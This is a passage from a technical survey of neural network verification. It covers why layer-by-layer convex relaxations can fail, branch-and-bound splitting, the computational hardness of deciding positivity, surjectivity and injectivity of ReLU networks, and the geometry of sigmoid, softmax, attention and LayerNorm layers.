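Mao and colleagues add a next layer that computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. ReLU neurons can compute this because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). On the two-dimensional part of the image, the result is 2 − (u₁ + u₂), which is at least 1 because u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 there. On the two segments along the axes, one of the outputs is 0, so one of the terms is 1. The true minimum is therefore 1. But the hull also contains (1, 1), where the result is 0, so a verifier that uses only the hull cannot prove any positive lower bound.

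The constraints of later layers do not remove the point (1, 1) if each constraint involves only neighbouring layers. To be sound, those constraints must allow every point of the set they start from, together with the activations that the later layers compute from it. The later layers compute 0 from (1, 1), so the relaxation must allow an output of 0. Similarly, for any network f₂ ∘ f₁, a layer-by-layer relaxation cannot give a lower bound above the minimum of f₂ over conv(f₁(X)), even if the true minimum over f₁(X) is higher.

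### Errors of any size

If we multiply the last layer by T, the true minimum becomes T, while the hull still allows an output of 0. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that for every input polytope with more than one point and every T, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least T above the best layer-by-layer lower bound. A similar statement holds for upper bounds. They checked all their results and proofs in Lean.

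Their construction first maps the input polytope onto the interval [−1, 1] with an affine map. A layer then sends each t in this interval to (t + 1, max(0, t)). Its image is a bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1), and the hull of that line contains (1, 0.5). The rest of the network computes

2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|.

This is 0 at (1, 0.5) and at least T on the bent line.

One might object that multiplying by T also stretches the true range of outputs, so the error does not grow relative to that range. But the relative error can be arbitrarily large too, as Mao and colleagues also prove. The worked layer gives a simple example. Let the rest of the network compute

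max(0, min(u₁, u₂, u₁ + u₂ − 1)).

This is 0 on the whole true image, where u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 or one of the outputs is 0, but it is 1 at (1, 1). So the network outputs 0 for every input in the square, yet no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove an upper bound below 1.

### Several layers at once

A relaxation can also take the convex hull over several neighbouring layers together. In the worked example, a hull over the whole network would cover both the first layer and the sum of absolute values, so it would give the exact minimum. Mao and colleagues prove that treating a fixed fraction of the layers together, such as 90 per cent, does not guarantee exact bounds, however close the fraction is to one, and that the error can again be arbitrarily large.

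The proof pads the network with layers that copy their input. The worked network has two layers up to u and three after it, if affine steps and ReLUs count as separate layers. Inserting 55 copying layers between these two parts brings the total to 60 and leaves the outputs unchanged. A relaxation that treats 90 per cent of the layers together covers 54 neighbouring layers at a time, so no group includes layers from both parts. The relaxation therefore passes only a convex set of values for u from the first part to the second, and that set contains (1, 1). A larger fraction requires more copying layers.

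This particular network is not hard to verify, because a program could delete the copying layers before it starts. The theorem shows only that treating a fixed fraction of the layers together cannot guarantee exact bounds for every network. Treating all the layers together does, but it requires computing the hull of the graph of the whole network.

### Rewriting the network

Changing the network without changing its outputs can also make the bounds exact. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the output y over the input set. Mao and colleagues append the function

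m + max(0, y − m) − max(0, y − n),

which leaves every number between m and n unchanged and moves all others to the nearer end of that range. The difference between its two ReLU outputs always lies between 0 and n − m. This is a pair of linear inequalities, so it remains true on the convex hull, and a relaxation that treats the two neurons together therefore gives exactly the bounds m and n.

This is not a practical method, because one must know the exact bounds to build the added layers. Mao and colleagues use it to show that for every continuous piecewise linear function and every input polytope, some network has exact bounds under joint relaxation. They contrast this with the theorem of Baader and colleagues about max(x₁, x₂), but the two results ask for different things. Baader and colleagues require one network to have exact bounds on every box, whereas the rewritten network only needs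 them on one given input set. For one given set, intervals are enough if we write the same function as

n − max(0, (n − m) − max(0, y − m)).

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one lies between 0 and n − m, and the result lies between m and n.

Joint relaxation has an advantage for the function max(x₁, x₂). The network x₂ + y, where y = max(0, x₁ − x₂), has exact joint bounds on every box, because its output is linear in x₂ and y, and a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull. By the theorem of Baader and colleagues, no network for this function has exact bounds on every box under the triangle relaxation.

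### Splitting the problem

The theorems on unbounded error concern a single relaxation of the whole problem. Practical verifiers usually use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts whenever the relaxation's bound is too weak. The parts together cover the input set, so the smallest of their lower bounds is a lower bound for the whole.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes splitting the input set from splitting a neuron into its on and off cases. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) favors splitting neurons because the number of input regions grows too fast in high dimensions. For example, halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

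In the worked example, splitting the two neurons of the first layer recovers the true minimum of |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|:

| Part of the square | Lower bound from triangles | Lower bound from the joint hull |
|---|---|---|
| The whole square | 0 | 0 |
| First neuron off | 1 | 1 |
| First neuron on | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First neuron on, second on | 1 | 1 |
| First neuron on, second off | 1 | 1 |

If the first neuron is off, then u₁ = 0 and |u₁ − 1| = 1. The bound is already exact, so the second neuron can stay unstable. If the first neuron is on, then u₁ = z₁ and the second pre-activation ranges over [−3, 1]. The triangle for the second neuron gives u₂ ≤ (z₂ + 3)/4, and since z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, it follows that u₂ ≤ 1 − u₁/4. The point (1, 0.75) satisfies this inequality and gives the bound 0.25.

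Splitting the second neuron as well completes the proof. When both neurons are on, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, so the result is at least 1. When the second is off, u₂ = 0, so the term |u₂ − 1| is 1. Three final parts are enough to prove the bound of 1, although the layer has four activation patterns. To prove only that the result is always above 0.2, one split is enough.

The verifier must recompute the ranges after each split to get the full benefit. If it switched the first neuron on but kept the old range [−3, 2] for the second, the second neuron's triangle would still allow (1, 1), and the bound for that part would stay at 0.

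Neuron splitting always ends, at the latest when each part has a single activation pattern, because a linear programme then gives that part's exact bound. A good relaxation can settle many parts long before that.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) stresses that the choice of which neuron to split first can matter a great deal. Mao and colleagues consider a network that finds the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1 by comparing them one after another. Joint relaxation proves the upper bound of 1 without any splits, but when each neuron is relaxed separately, branch and bound can need 2ᵈ⁻¹ final parts, or 512 for ten numbers.

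That count assumes that the verifier splits the comparisons from first to last. Splitting them from last to first gives only d final parts, or ten instead of 512. If the last number is the largest, the output equals that number, which is at most 1, so that part needs no further splitting. Otherwise the problem reduces to the other d − 1 numbers, and the verifier repeats the step.

Mao and colleagues also prove that joint relaxation never needs more parts than single-neuron relaxation, when each is measured by its worst order of splits. Their single-neuron rule keeps splitting until every neuron in a part is stable. A verifier that stops as soon as its bound proves the property can finish earlier, as the one using triangles did in the worked example when the first neuron was off. So the theorem does not show which relaxation is faster in practice, especially since joint bounds take longer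 to compute.

### Better enclosures inside the search

The quality of the relaxation still matters with splitting. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study inputs within a given Euclidean distance of an image. These inputs form a ball, which is convex but not a polyhedron. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image.

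An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, encloses the pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. This works badly when the weights turn the ball into a narrow, tilted ellipsoid. Chiu and colleagues store the affine map together with the set it acts on, much as a star set does, so the first affine step loses nothing. Their program also sets the slopes of its linear bounds to suit the smaller set.

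The table shows results for two of their networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. Each figure is the percentage of test images for which the method proved that no change within the given distance alters the network's correct classification. The last row gives the percentage still classified correctly under an attack, which is an upper limit on the percentage any sound method can prove.

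| Method | Digits, distance 0.25 | Photographs, distance 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, no splitting | 0 | 0.5 |
| β-CROWN, with splitting | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Original SDP-CROWN, no splitting | 33 | 9 |
| Affine-image method, no splitting | 90.5 | 39.5 |
| Affine-image method, with splitting | 96.5 | 49 |
| Upper limit from attacks | 98.5 | 63.5 |

The methods that split had a limit of 150 seconds per image. On the digits, splitting with a loose relaxation proved almost nothing in that time, while the tighter relaxation proved 90.5 per cent without splitting, in an average of about four seconds per image. For 14.5 per cent of the photographs, the attack found no violation and the verifier found no proof.

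## How hard it is to determine the image

A better program could settle some of the photographs left undecided in the last section's experiments. But there is strong evidence that no program can answer such questions quickly for every ReLU network, even though the image is always a finite union of polyhedra.

If a network f has d inputs and one output, its image f(ℝᵈ) is a single interval because f is continuous, but finding where that interval ends is hard. The positivity problem is only to decide whether the interval contains a number above zero. If it doesn't, f(ℝᵈ) lies inside (−∞, 0], which is one of the simplest properties a verifier could try to prove.

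### NP-hardness

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in N, the number of bits in its input. Here the input is the weights and biases. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Positivity is in NP because an activation pattern can serve as the certificate. The function f is affine on that pattern's region, so we can check whether f is positive somewhere in it by solving a linear programme.

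A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. An efficient algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have certificates.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that positivity is NP-complete even with one hidden layer and no biases. They start from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights wᵢⱼ. The question is whether one can divide the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. This problem is NP-complete. To translate it, give each node i an input xᵢ and let

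f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ(max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)) = Σ wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

with one term per edge. If x is 1 on one group and 0 on the other, f(x) is the total weight between the groups, so a positive division gives a positive output.

For the converse, |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the length of the interval of thresholds t that separate xᵢ from xⱼ. So f(x) is the integral over t of the total weight between the nodes with xᵢ > t and the rest. If f(x) is positive, this weight must be positive for at least one t.

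For example, take three nodes with w₁₂ = 3 and w₁₃ = w₂₃ = −2. Separating node 1 from the others gives a weight of 3 − 2 = 1, and f(1, 0, 0) = 1. If w₁₂ is 1 instead, the three possible divisions have weights −1, −1 and −4, so f is never positive. A graph with 100 nodes has 2⁹⁹ − 1 divisions, too many to check one by one.

The problem remains hard even when the inputs are restricted to a small set. A network without biases satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ ≥ 0, so if it is positive anywhere, it is positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Deciding whether it is positive somewhere in a tiny ball around the origin is therefore as hard as deciding whether it is positive anywhere in the whole space. An affine change of coordinates extends the argument to balls centered elsewhere. Froese, Grillo and Skutella conclude that verification is coNP-hard for practically every family of input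 sets that contain a ball.

Estimating the maximum of f to within a constant factor is also hard. On such a ball the maximum is either zero or positive, and an estimate this accurate would distinguish the two cases. So no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such an estimate unless P = NP. Unlike Mao and colleagues' theorem on layer-by-layer relaxations, this result applies to every polynomial-time method.

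### Positivity as a question about zonotopes

With one hidden layer and no biases, positivity has an equivalent form that mentions no network. A neuron with output weight c contributes c·max(0, w·x), which equals max(0, cw·x) if c ≥ 0 and −max(0, |c|w·x) if c < 0. Every such network therefore has the form

f(x) = Σ max(0, aᵢ·x) − Σ max(0, bⱼ·x).

Let Z(a) be the zonotope that the vectors aᵢ generate, meaning the set of all sums Σtᵢaᵢ with every tᵢ between 0 and 1, and define Z(b) in the same way. The number max(0, aᵢ·x) is the largest value of tᵢ(aᵢ·x) for tᵢ in [0, 1], because the best choice is tᵢ = 1 if aᵢ·x is positive and tᵢ = 0 otherwise. We can choose each tᵢ separately, so

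Σ max(0, aᵢ·x) = the maximum of y·x over all y in Z(a).

The same holds for the vectors bⱼ, so f(x) compares the maxima of one linear function over two zonotopes.

If Z(a) lies inside Z(b), the maximum of x·y over Z(a) is at most the maximum over Z(b), so f(x) ≤ 0 for every x. If some point p of Z(a) lies outside Z(b), then p violates one of the inequalities that define the polytope Z(b), say x·y ≤ e. For this x, the maximum over Z(a) is at least x·p > e, while the maximum over Z(b) is at most e, so f(x) > 0. Hence f(x) ≤ 0 for every x exactly when Z(a) ⊆ Z(b).

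We can check this on the inequality

max(0, x₁ + x₂) ≤ max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂).

The left side has the single vector a = (1, 1), which generates the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The right side has b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), which generate the unit square. The segment is a diagonal of the square, so the inequality holds for every x. The reverse inequality fails because the corner (1, 0) is not on the diagonal. The direction x = (1, −1) separates the corner from the diagonal, since y·x is 1 at the corner and 0 at every point y on the diagonal, so at this x the right side is 1 and the left side is 0.

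It is easy to test whether a single point y belongs to Z(b) by using a linear programme to search for weights tⱼ with Σtⱼbⱼ = y. Z(b) contains Z(a) exactly when every vertex of Z(a) passes this test. But n vectors in d dimensions can generate a zonotope with about nᵈ⁻¹ vertices, so testing them all is practical only when d is small.

### Few inputs

The graph network has as many inputs as the graph has nodes, so its hard cases have many inputs. For networks with few inputs, one can list all the regions on which the network is affine. Let d be the number of inputs, n the width (the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer), and ℓ the number of layers including the output layer, so that a network with one hidden layer has ℓ = 2.

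The first hidden layer cuts the input space along at most n hyperplanes, which gives at most R(n, d) regions by the earlier formula. For fixed d, R(n, d) grows like nᵈ. On each region, the next layer's pre-activations are affine functions of x, so that layer cuts the region into at most R(n, d) parts. After ℓ − 1 hidden layers there are at most R(n, d)^(ℓ−1) regions, or roughly n^((ℓ−1)d). For Xiang and colleagues' network, where R(7, 3) = 64, the bound is 64⁷, about 4.4 trillion. This is far fewer than the number of activation patterns but far more than the 1,250 polyhedra their program found.

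In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show that listing the regions and solving linear programmes on each takes n^((ℓ−1)d) time, multiplied by a polynomial in N. This method decides positivity and whether f(P) lies inside Q for any polyhedra P and Q.

For fixed d and ℓ this running time is polynomial, but its exponent grows with d, so it can be impractical even when d is small. With n = 1,000 and d = 5, nᵈ is 10¹⁵, while an algorithm that took 2ᵈn² steps would need only 32 million. Algorithms of the second type are called fixed-parameter tractable, which means that their running time is some function of d times a fixed power of N.

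For positivity it does not, as Froese and colleagues prove by encoding another graph problem in a network. Suppose each node of a graph has one of k colours, and we want to find k nodes, one of each colour, that all have edges to one another (a clique). Trying every combination takes about Vᵏ steps for V nodes, and experts believe no fixed-parameter algorithm exists when k is the small quantity. Problems at least as hard as this one in that sense are called W[1]-hard.

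The network has one input per colour, so d = k. Each node gets a whole number, and setting the input for red near a red node's number selects that node. The hidden layer computes two kinds of spikes, each from three neurons as in the spike function of the first section:

- For each colour, a spike of height 1 and half-width 1/8 at the number of every node of that colour.
- For each pair of colours, a spike of height 1 and half-width 1/4 in the sum of the two inputs, located at the sum of the numbers of every two nodes with an edge between them.

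No two pairs of numbers may have the same sum. With red nodes 1 and 2 and blue nodes 4 and 8, the four red-blue sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10, so each sum identifies its pair. If the blue nodes were 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would have the same sum as one between 2 and 3.

The network adds up all the spikes. The total has T = k + k(k − 1)/2 terms, one per colour and one per pair of colours, and each is at most 1. At a clique, every term is 1 and the total is T. In the example, if the only edge joins 2 and 4, the input (2, 4) gives 3, while (1, 4) gives 2. If the total exceeds T − 1 anywhere, every term is positive there. Each input is then within 1/8 of some node's number, and the sum of each pair of inputs is within 1/4 of the number of a real edge, so the selected nodes form a clique. Subtracting T − 1 from the output gives a network that is positive somewhere exactly when the graph contains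 such a clique.

Positivity with one hidden layer is therefore W[1]-hard in d. It remains W[1]-hard when the biases are removed by adding one input, so zonotope containment is also W[1]-hard. This answered a question open since a 2025 conference paper.

The lower bound on the running time assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. If so, the exponent in the running time of any algorithm for positivity grows at least in proportion to d.

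### Many layers

Depth makes matters worse. Above W[1] there are further classes W[2], W[3] and so on, defined by logic circuits with more and more levels of large AND and OR gates. For every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in d. Their networks use one layer per level of gates. If s is the sum of m values between 0 and 1, then

max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1)

acts as an OR, since it is positive when at least one value is positive, and

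max(0, s − m + 1) − max(0, s − m)

acts as an AND, since it is positive only when all of them are.

If the number of layers has no limit, positivity is NP-hard even for a network with a single input, because one number can encode many choices as its digits, as 472 encodes 4, 7 and 2. The first layers extract the digits one by one, and the remaining layers check the choices.

Froese and colleagues call listing the regions "essentially optimal" under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If either ℓ or d is fixed, the exponent must grow in proportion to the other. When both vary, no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)², which rules out an exponent of ℓ + d, for example. These bounds still allow the exponent to be reduced by a constant factor, and whether an algorithm could run in time n^(cd) for some c < 1 is open. At n = 1,000 and d = 4, halving the exponent would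 reduce 10¹² steps to 10⁶.

### Surjectivity

A ReLU network f with one output is surjective if its image is the whole real line. Let f₀ be the same network with all biases set to zero. Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove that f is surjective exactly when f₀ takes both positive and negative values. Because ReLU never increases distances, removing the biases changes the output by at most a constant K, so |f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ K for every x. If f₀(v) > 0, then f₀(tv) = tf₀(v) for t > 0, which grows without bound as t increases, and so does f(tv). Similarly, if f₀ takes a negative value, f is unbounded below. If f₀ takes both signs, f therefore takes every real value, because it is continuous. Conversely, if f₀ is never negative, f never falls below −K, and if f₀ is never positive, f never rises above K, so f is not surjective in either case.

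If the layer of the worked example is defined on the whole plane and followed by the output u₁ − u₂, the network is surjective. This is because, without biases, the output is 1.5 at x = (0, −1) and −1.5 at x = (0, 1). The score 2u₁ + 2u₂ − 1 is not surjective, because without biases it is never negative. With biases, its image is [−1, ∞).

With one hidden layer, it is easy to find an input where f₀ is not zero, unless f₀ is zero everywhere. Finding a value of the opposite sign is the positivity problem again (for f₀ or −f₀), so deciding surjectivity is NP-complete and just as hard as positivity for small d. With a single input, the signs of f₀(1) and f₀(−1) determine whether the network is surjective at any depth. With two inputs and no limit on depth, deciding surjectivity is NP-hard.

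### Injectivity and the rank criterion

A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. This matters for running a network backwards, for instance to recover the list of numbers from which an image generator made a picture. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact criterion for layers without biases, which also holds with biases in this form: the layer is injective exactly when, at every input x, the weight vectors of the neurons with pre-activation at least zero span the whole input space, i.e. have rank d.

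Suppose the condition fails at x. Then some non-zero direction v is perpendicular to all those weight vectors, so moving along v leaves the pre-activations of their neurons unchanged. The other neurons have negative pre-activations, so they stay off if the step is small enough. So x and x + εv give the same output for a small enough ε > 0.

Conversely, suppose two different inputs x and y give the same output, and let m be their midpoint. Each neuron either has the same positive pre-activation at both inputs, or a pre-activation of at most zero at both. In the first case, its pre-activation is constant along the segment from x to y. In the second, it is negative at m unless it is zero along the whole segment. So every neuron whose pre-activation is at least zero at m has a constant pre-activation along the segment, and its weight vector is perpendicular to y − x. These weight vectors therefore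 do not span the input space, and the condition fails at m.

Puthawala and colleagues tried to reduce layers with biases to layers without them by deleting the neurons with negative bias and dropping the remaining biases. Froese, Grillo and Skutella found a counterexample. The layer (max(0, x − 1), max(0, 1 − x)) is injective, but this reduction leaves max(0, −x), which sends every positive x to 0. They then proved the criterion for arbitrary biases.

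An injective layer with d inputs needs at least 2d neurons. Far from the origin in a typical direction, at least d neurons must be on. Those neurons are off in the opposite direction, so at least d others must be on there. The worked layer has two inputs and only two neurons, so it needs at least two more. Adding neurons that compute max(0, −z₁) and max(0, −z₂) makes it injective. Subtracting their outputs from u₁ and u₂ gives z₁ and z₂, which determine the input because W is invertible.

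Deciding injectivity is coNP-complete even for one layer. Checking the rank in every region takes about mᵈ steps for m neurons and input dimension d, but Froese, Grillo and Skutella found a fixed-parameter algorithm. It searches for an input where the rank is too low, and keeps a list of neurons that must be on at that input and whose weight vectors are linearly independent. At each step it considers the inputs where all the listed neurons are on. If every neuron whose weight vector would raise the rank is off at one of these inputs, the search succeeds. Otherwise, at least one such neuron is on at each of these inputs, and Helly's theorem implies that this remains true for some choice of d + 1 of these neurons. The algorithm tries adding each of the d + 1 neurons to the list in turn. Every addition raises the rank by one, so a branch ends after at most d additions, and the search has about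 (d + 1)ᵈ branches.

With d = 5 inputs and m = 1,000 neurons, (d + 1)ᵈ is 7,776 and mᵈ is 10¹⁵. The search can stop once it reaches rank d, no matter how many other neurons are on, whereas positivity depends on every neuron's contribution to the sum.

| Question | One hidden layer | One hidden layer, few inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is f ever positive? | NP-complete | Exponent must grow with d |
| Is f surjective? | NP-complete | Exponent must grow with d |
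| Is the layer injective? | coNP-complete | About (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial |
| Is f zero everywhere? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Is f convex? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

With two hidden layers, the exponent must grow with d for all five questions, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For injectivity, Froese and colleagues take a network f for which positivity is hard, and add an input t and the output

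h = t − 2 max(0, t) + 2 max(0, t − f(x)).

The new network outputs x and h. Where f(x) ≤ 0, h increases with t, so the output determines t. Where f(x) > 0, h rises, falls and rises again as t increases, and takes the value −f(x) at both t = −f(x) and t = f(x). The new network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive.

### Trained networks

These theorems concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some networks, but the theorems don't imply that it fails on the networks people train. The hard examples use spikes arranged by hand to encode a graph, and nothing suggests that training on photographs or flight data produces such networks. The lower bounds also describe how running time grows, so they give no minimum time for any particular network.

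Counts measured on trained networks are far below the worst case. For an ACAS Xu network, the region bound is R(50, 5)⁶, about 1.8 × 10³⁸, but Tran and colleagues computed an image with 421 stars. Their input set covered only part of the input space, though, and larger sets were much harder.

It is hard to tell in advance which networks will be easy. Small or sparse weights do not guarantee it, because Froese and colleagues' hard networks with one hidden layer have only a few non-zero weights per neuron, all of moderate size. A guarantee would require an assumption that keeps the number of regions small, and they write that it is unclear which assumption would be natural or whether trained networks would satisfy it. Counting the regions first is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting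 them is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that even approximate counts are hard to compute with two or more.

Some designs avoid the hard cases. Including a negated copy of every neuron, as in the enlarged worked layer, is enough to make a layer injective, so no search is needed. Wide random layers are nearly always injective too. Puthawala and colleagues prove that, with independent, normally distributed weights and no biases, the probability of injectivity tends to 1 as d grows if the layer has at least 10.5 neurons per input, and to 0 if it has at most 3.3. For lower bounds on an output, one can use an input-convex network, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative. Replacing each u = max(0, z) with u ≥ 0 and u ≥ z leaves the minimum unchanged, because increasing u cannot lower the output. A single linear programme therefore finds the exact minimum over a polytope,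 however many regions the network has.

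## Smooth activations, attention and normalisation

The exact results so far apply to networks that are affine on each of finitely many polyhedra. Most current networks contain smooth activation functions, attention or normalisation layers, which have no affine pieces. Their images are usually not finite unions of polyhedra, but part of the polyhedral description still applies to each.

### Sigmoid and tanh

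The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises continuously from near 0 to near 1. A sigmoid layer applies this function to each pre-activation separately, so it maps a box of pre-activations to a box of outputs. If both pre-activations range over [−3, 2], as in the worked example, both outputs range over [σ(−3), σ(2)], or about [0.047, 0.881].

The sigmoid can bend a slanted segment into a curve. The top edge of the square in the worked example has pre-activations from (−3, 0) to (−1, 2), with midpoint (−2, 1). The sigmoid sends the ends to (0.047, 0.5) and (0.269, 0.881) and the midpoint to (0.119, 0.731). The midpoint between the images of the ends is (0.158, 0.690), which is not on the curve, so the image of this edge is not convex.

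The image of the whole square happens to be convex. The sigmoid is one-to-one, so the image of the parallelogram of pre-activations is the intersection of the images of its four half-planes. Writing u and v for the two outputs, the half-plane z₂ ≤ z₁ + 3 becomes

v ≤ e³u / (1 + (e³ − 1)u).

The right-hand side is a concave function of u, so the region below it is convex. The other three sides of the image also bend outwards. So with sigmoids in place of ReLUs, the layer's image is a convex region with four curved sides, and no finite list of linear inequalities describes it.

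The sigmoid σ maps the real line onto the open interval (0, 1), which is not closed. A compact input set still has a closed image, because σ is continuous. The function tanh(t) = 2σ(2t) − 1 is a rescaled sigmoid with image (−1, 1) and behaves the same way.

### Softmax

Softmax turns n scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The vectors of n non-negative weights that sum to 1 form a simplex, which is a triangle for n = 3. Softmax can produce any point p in the interior of the simplex, from the scores sᵢ = log pᵢ, but no point on the boundary, where some weight is zero. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the score vectors that produce a given p form a line.

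Softmax sends boxes to polytopes, although it is not affine. Suppose each score sᵢ ranges over [lᵢ, uᵢ]. A weight vector p is in the image exactly when some shift c satisfies lᵢ ≤ log pᵢ + c ≤ uᵢ for every i. Eliminating c with a Fourier–Motzkin step gives log pᵢ − log pⱼ ≤ uᵢ − lⱼ, or

pᵢ ≤ e^(uᵢ − lⱼ) pⱼ for every i and j.

These inequalities are linear in p. For three scores in [−1, 1], they restrict p to a hexagon inside the triangle, and every weight lies between 0.063 and 0.787. Conditions that involve more than a difference of two scores can give curved boundaries. For example, s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2s₃ becomes p₁p₂ ≤ p₃².

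If a property concerns only the label a classifier assigns, a verifier can skip a final softmax and work with the scores that enter it, because the largest score receives the largest weight.

### Attention

An attention head receives a sequence of vectors a₁, …, aₙ. In the version that language models use to generate text, its output at position i is

bᵢ = wᵢ₁Va₁ + … + wᵢᵢVaᵢ,

where the weights are the softmax of the scores (Kaⱼ)ᵀ(Qaᵢ) for j ≤ i. The matrices K, Q and V are fixed after training. The vectors Kaⱼ, Qaᵢ and Vaⱼ are called keys, queries and values. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output lies in the convex hull of the values.

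With the keys and values fixed, varying the query may not fill the convex hull of the values. For example, if the keys are the numbers −1, 0 and 1 and the query is a number q, the scores are −q, 0 and q. The weights then always satisfy w₁w₃ = w₂², and the middle weight never exceeds 1/3. If the values are the corners of a triangle, the outputs form a curve through the triangle's centre. If the keys are linearly independent, the query can produce any scores, and the outputs fill the interior of the hull.

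The set of outputs over all inputs is larger, because the values change with the input. At the first position, b₁ = Va₁, which can be any vector in the column space of V. The hull for each input is bounded, but the union of these hulls over all inputs is unbounded unless V is zero.

If each aⱼ ranges over the same convex set X, the set of possible outputs at one position is exactly VX, the image of X under the matrix V. Every output is V times a weighted average of points of X, so it lies in VX. Conversely, each point Va in VX is the output when every input equals a. So if X is a polyhedron, the set of possible outputs at one position is also a polyhedron.

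But outputs at different positions constrain each other. Let all the vectors be single numbers, with V = 1 and KᵀQ = −1. Setting a₁ = a₂ shows that b₁ and b₂ can each take any value. However, if b₁ = 0, then a₁ = 0 and b₂ = a₂/(1 + e^(a₂²)), which is never above 0.28, so (b₁, b₂) = (0, 1) is impossible. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves more generally that, for a set of matrices K, Q and V with positive volume, b₂ is bounded whenever b₁ is.

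### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, takes a vector x with d entries, subtracts their mean from each entry, and divides the results by their standard deviation. It then multiplies entry i by a trained number γᵢ and adds another, βᵢ. For example, if every γᵢ is 1 and every βᵢ is 0, LayerNorm sends both (0, 1, 2) and (0, 10, 20) to about (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

Subtracting the mean projects x onto the hyperplane of vectors whose entries sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the vector length √d, so the outputs at this stage form a sphere inside that hyperplane. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, show that multiplying by γ generally turns this sphere into the surface of an ellipsoid. If d is at least 3 and no γᵢ is zero, the result is still a sphere only when all the γᵢ have the same absolute value. RMSNorm, a common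 variant that does not subtract the mean, gives an ellipsoid surface with semi-axes √d|γᵢ|.

Such a surface is not convex, because it contains pairs of opposite points but not its centre. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which LayerNorm sends a plane containing the constant vectors (those with all entries equal) to just two opposite points. The formula is undefined at the constant vectors themselves, because their standard deviation is zero.

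To avoid dividing by zero, software replaces the standard deviation s with √(s² + ε) for a small ε. The normalised vector then has length √d · s/√(s² + ε), which takes every value from 0 up to but not including √d. The image of the whole space is therefore a solid ellipsoid without its surface, and this set is convex. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, notes that typical inputs land near the surface. For s = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, for example, the length is only 0.0005 per cent below √d.

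### Linear, quadratic and polynomial enclosures

A verifier can enclose a smooth neuron between two lines, much as the triangle relaxation encloses a ReLU. On [−3, 2], the slope of σ is at least λ = σ′(−3) ≈ 0.045, so

σ(−3) + λ(x + 3) ≤ σ(x) ≤ σ(2) − λ(2 − x).

The lines are 0.61 apart, compared with 0.83 for the interval bounds. Tangent lines can give tighter bounds, but no finite set of lines gives the hull of the graph exactly, because the hull has a curved boundary.

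Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. On a piece of width h that does not cross zero, the graph lies between its chord and a parallel tangent, which are at most 0.012h² apart. Halving the width of each piece divides this bound by four. The gap never reaches zero, so splitting cannot give an exact description as it does for ReLU. It can still be enough to prove a property that holds with some margin.

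Quadratic constraints allow curved boundaries. The conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0 describe the ReLU graph exactly. For y = tanh(x), the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0 holds for every x, but it only restricts y to between 0 and x. At x = 3 it allows any y from 0 to 3, although tanh(3) is about 0.995.

In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) fit tighter quadratic constraints q(x, y) ≥ 0 to the range a neuron actually uses. Their program chooses each candidate q from sample points on and off the graph. Because this doesn't prove that the constraint holds between the sample points, the program then replaces tanh with a polynomial that has a proven error bound, and tries to prove that q is non-negative on the resulting strip by writing it with sums of squares.

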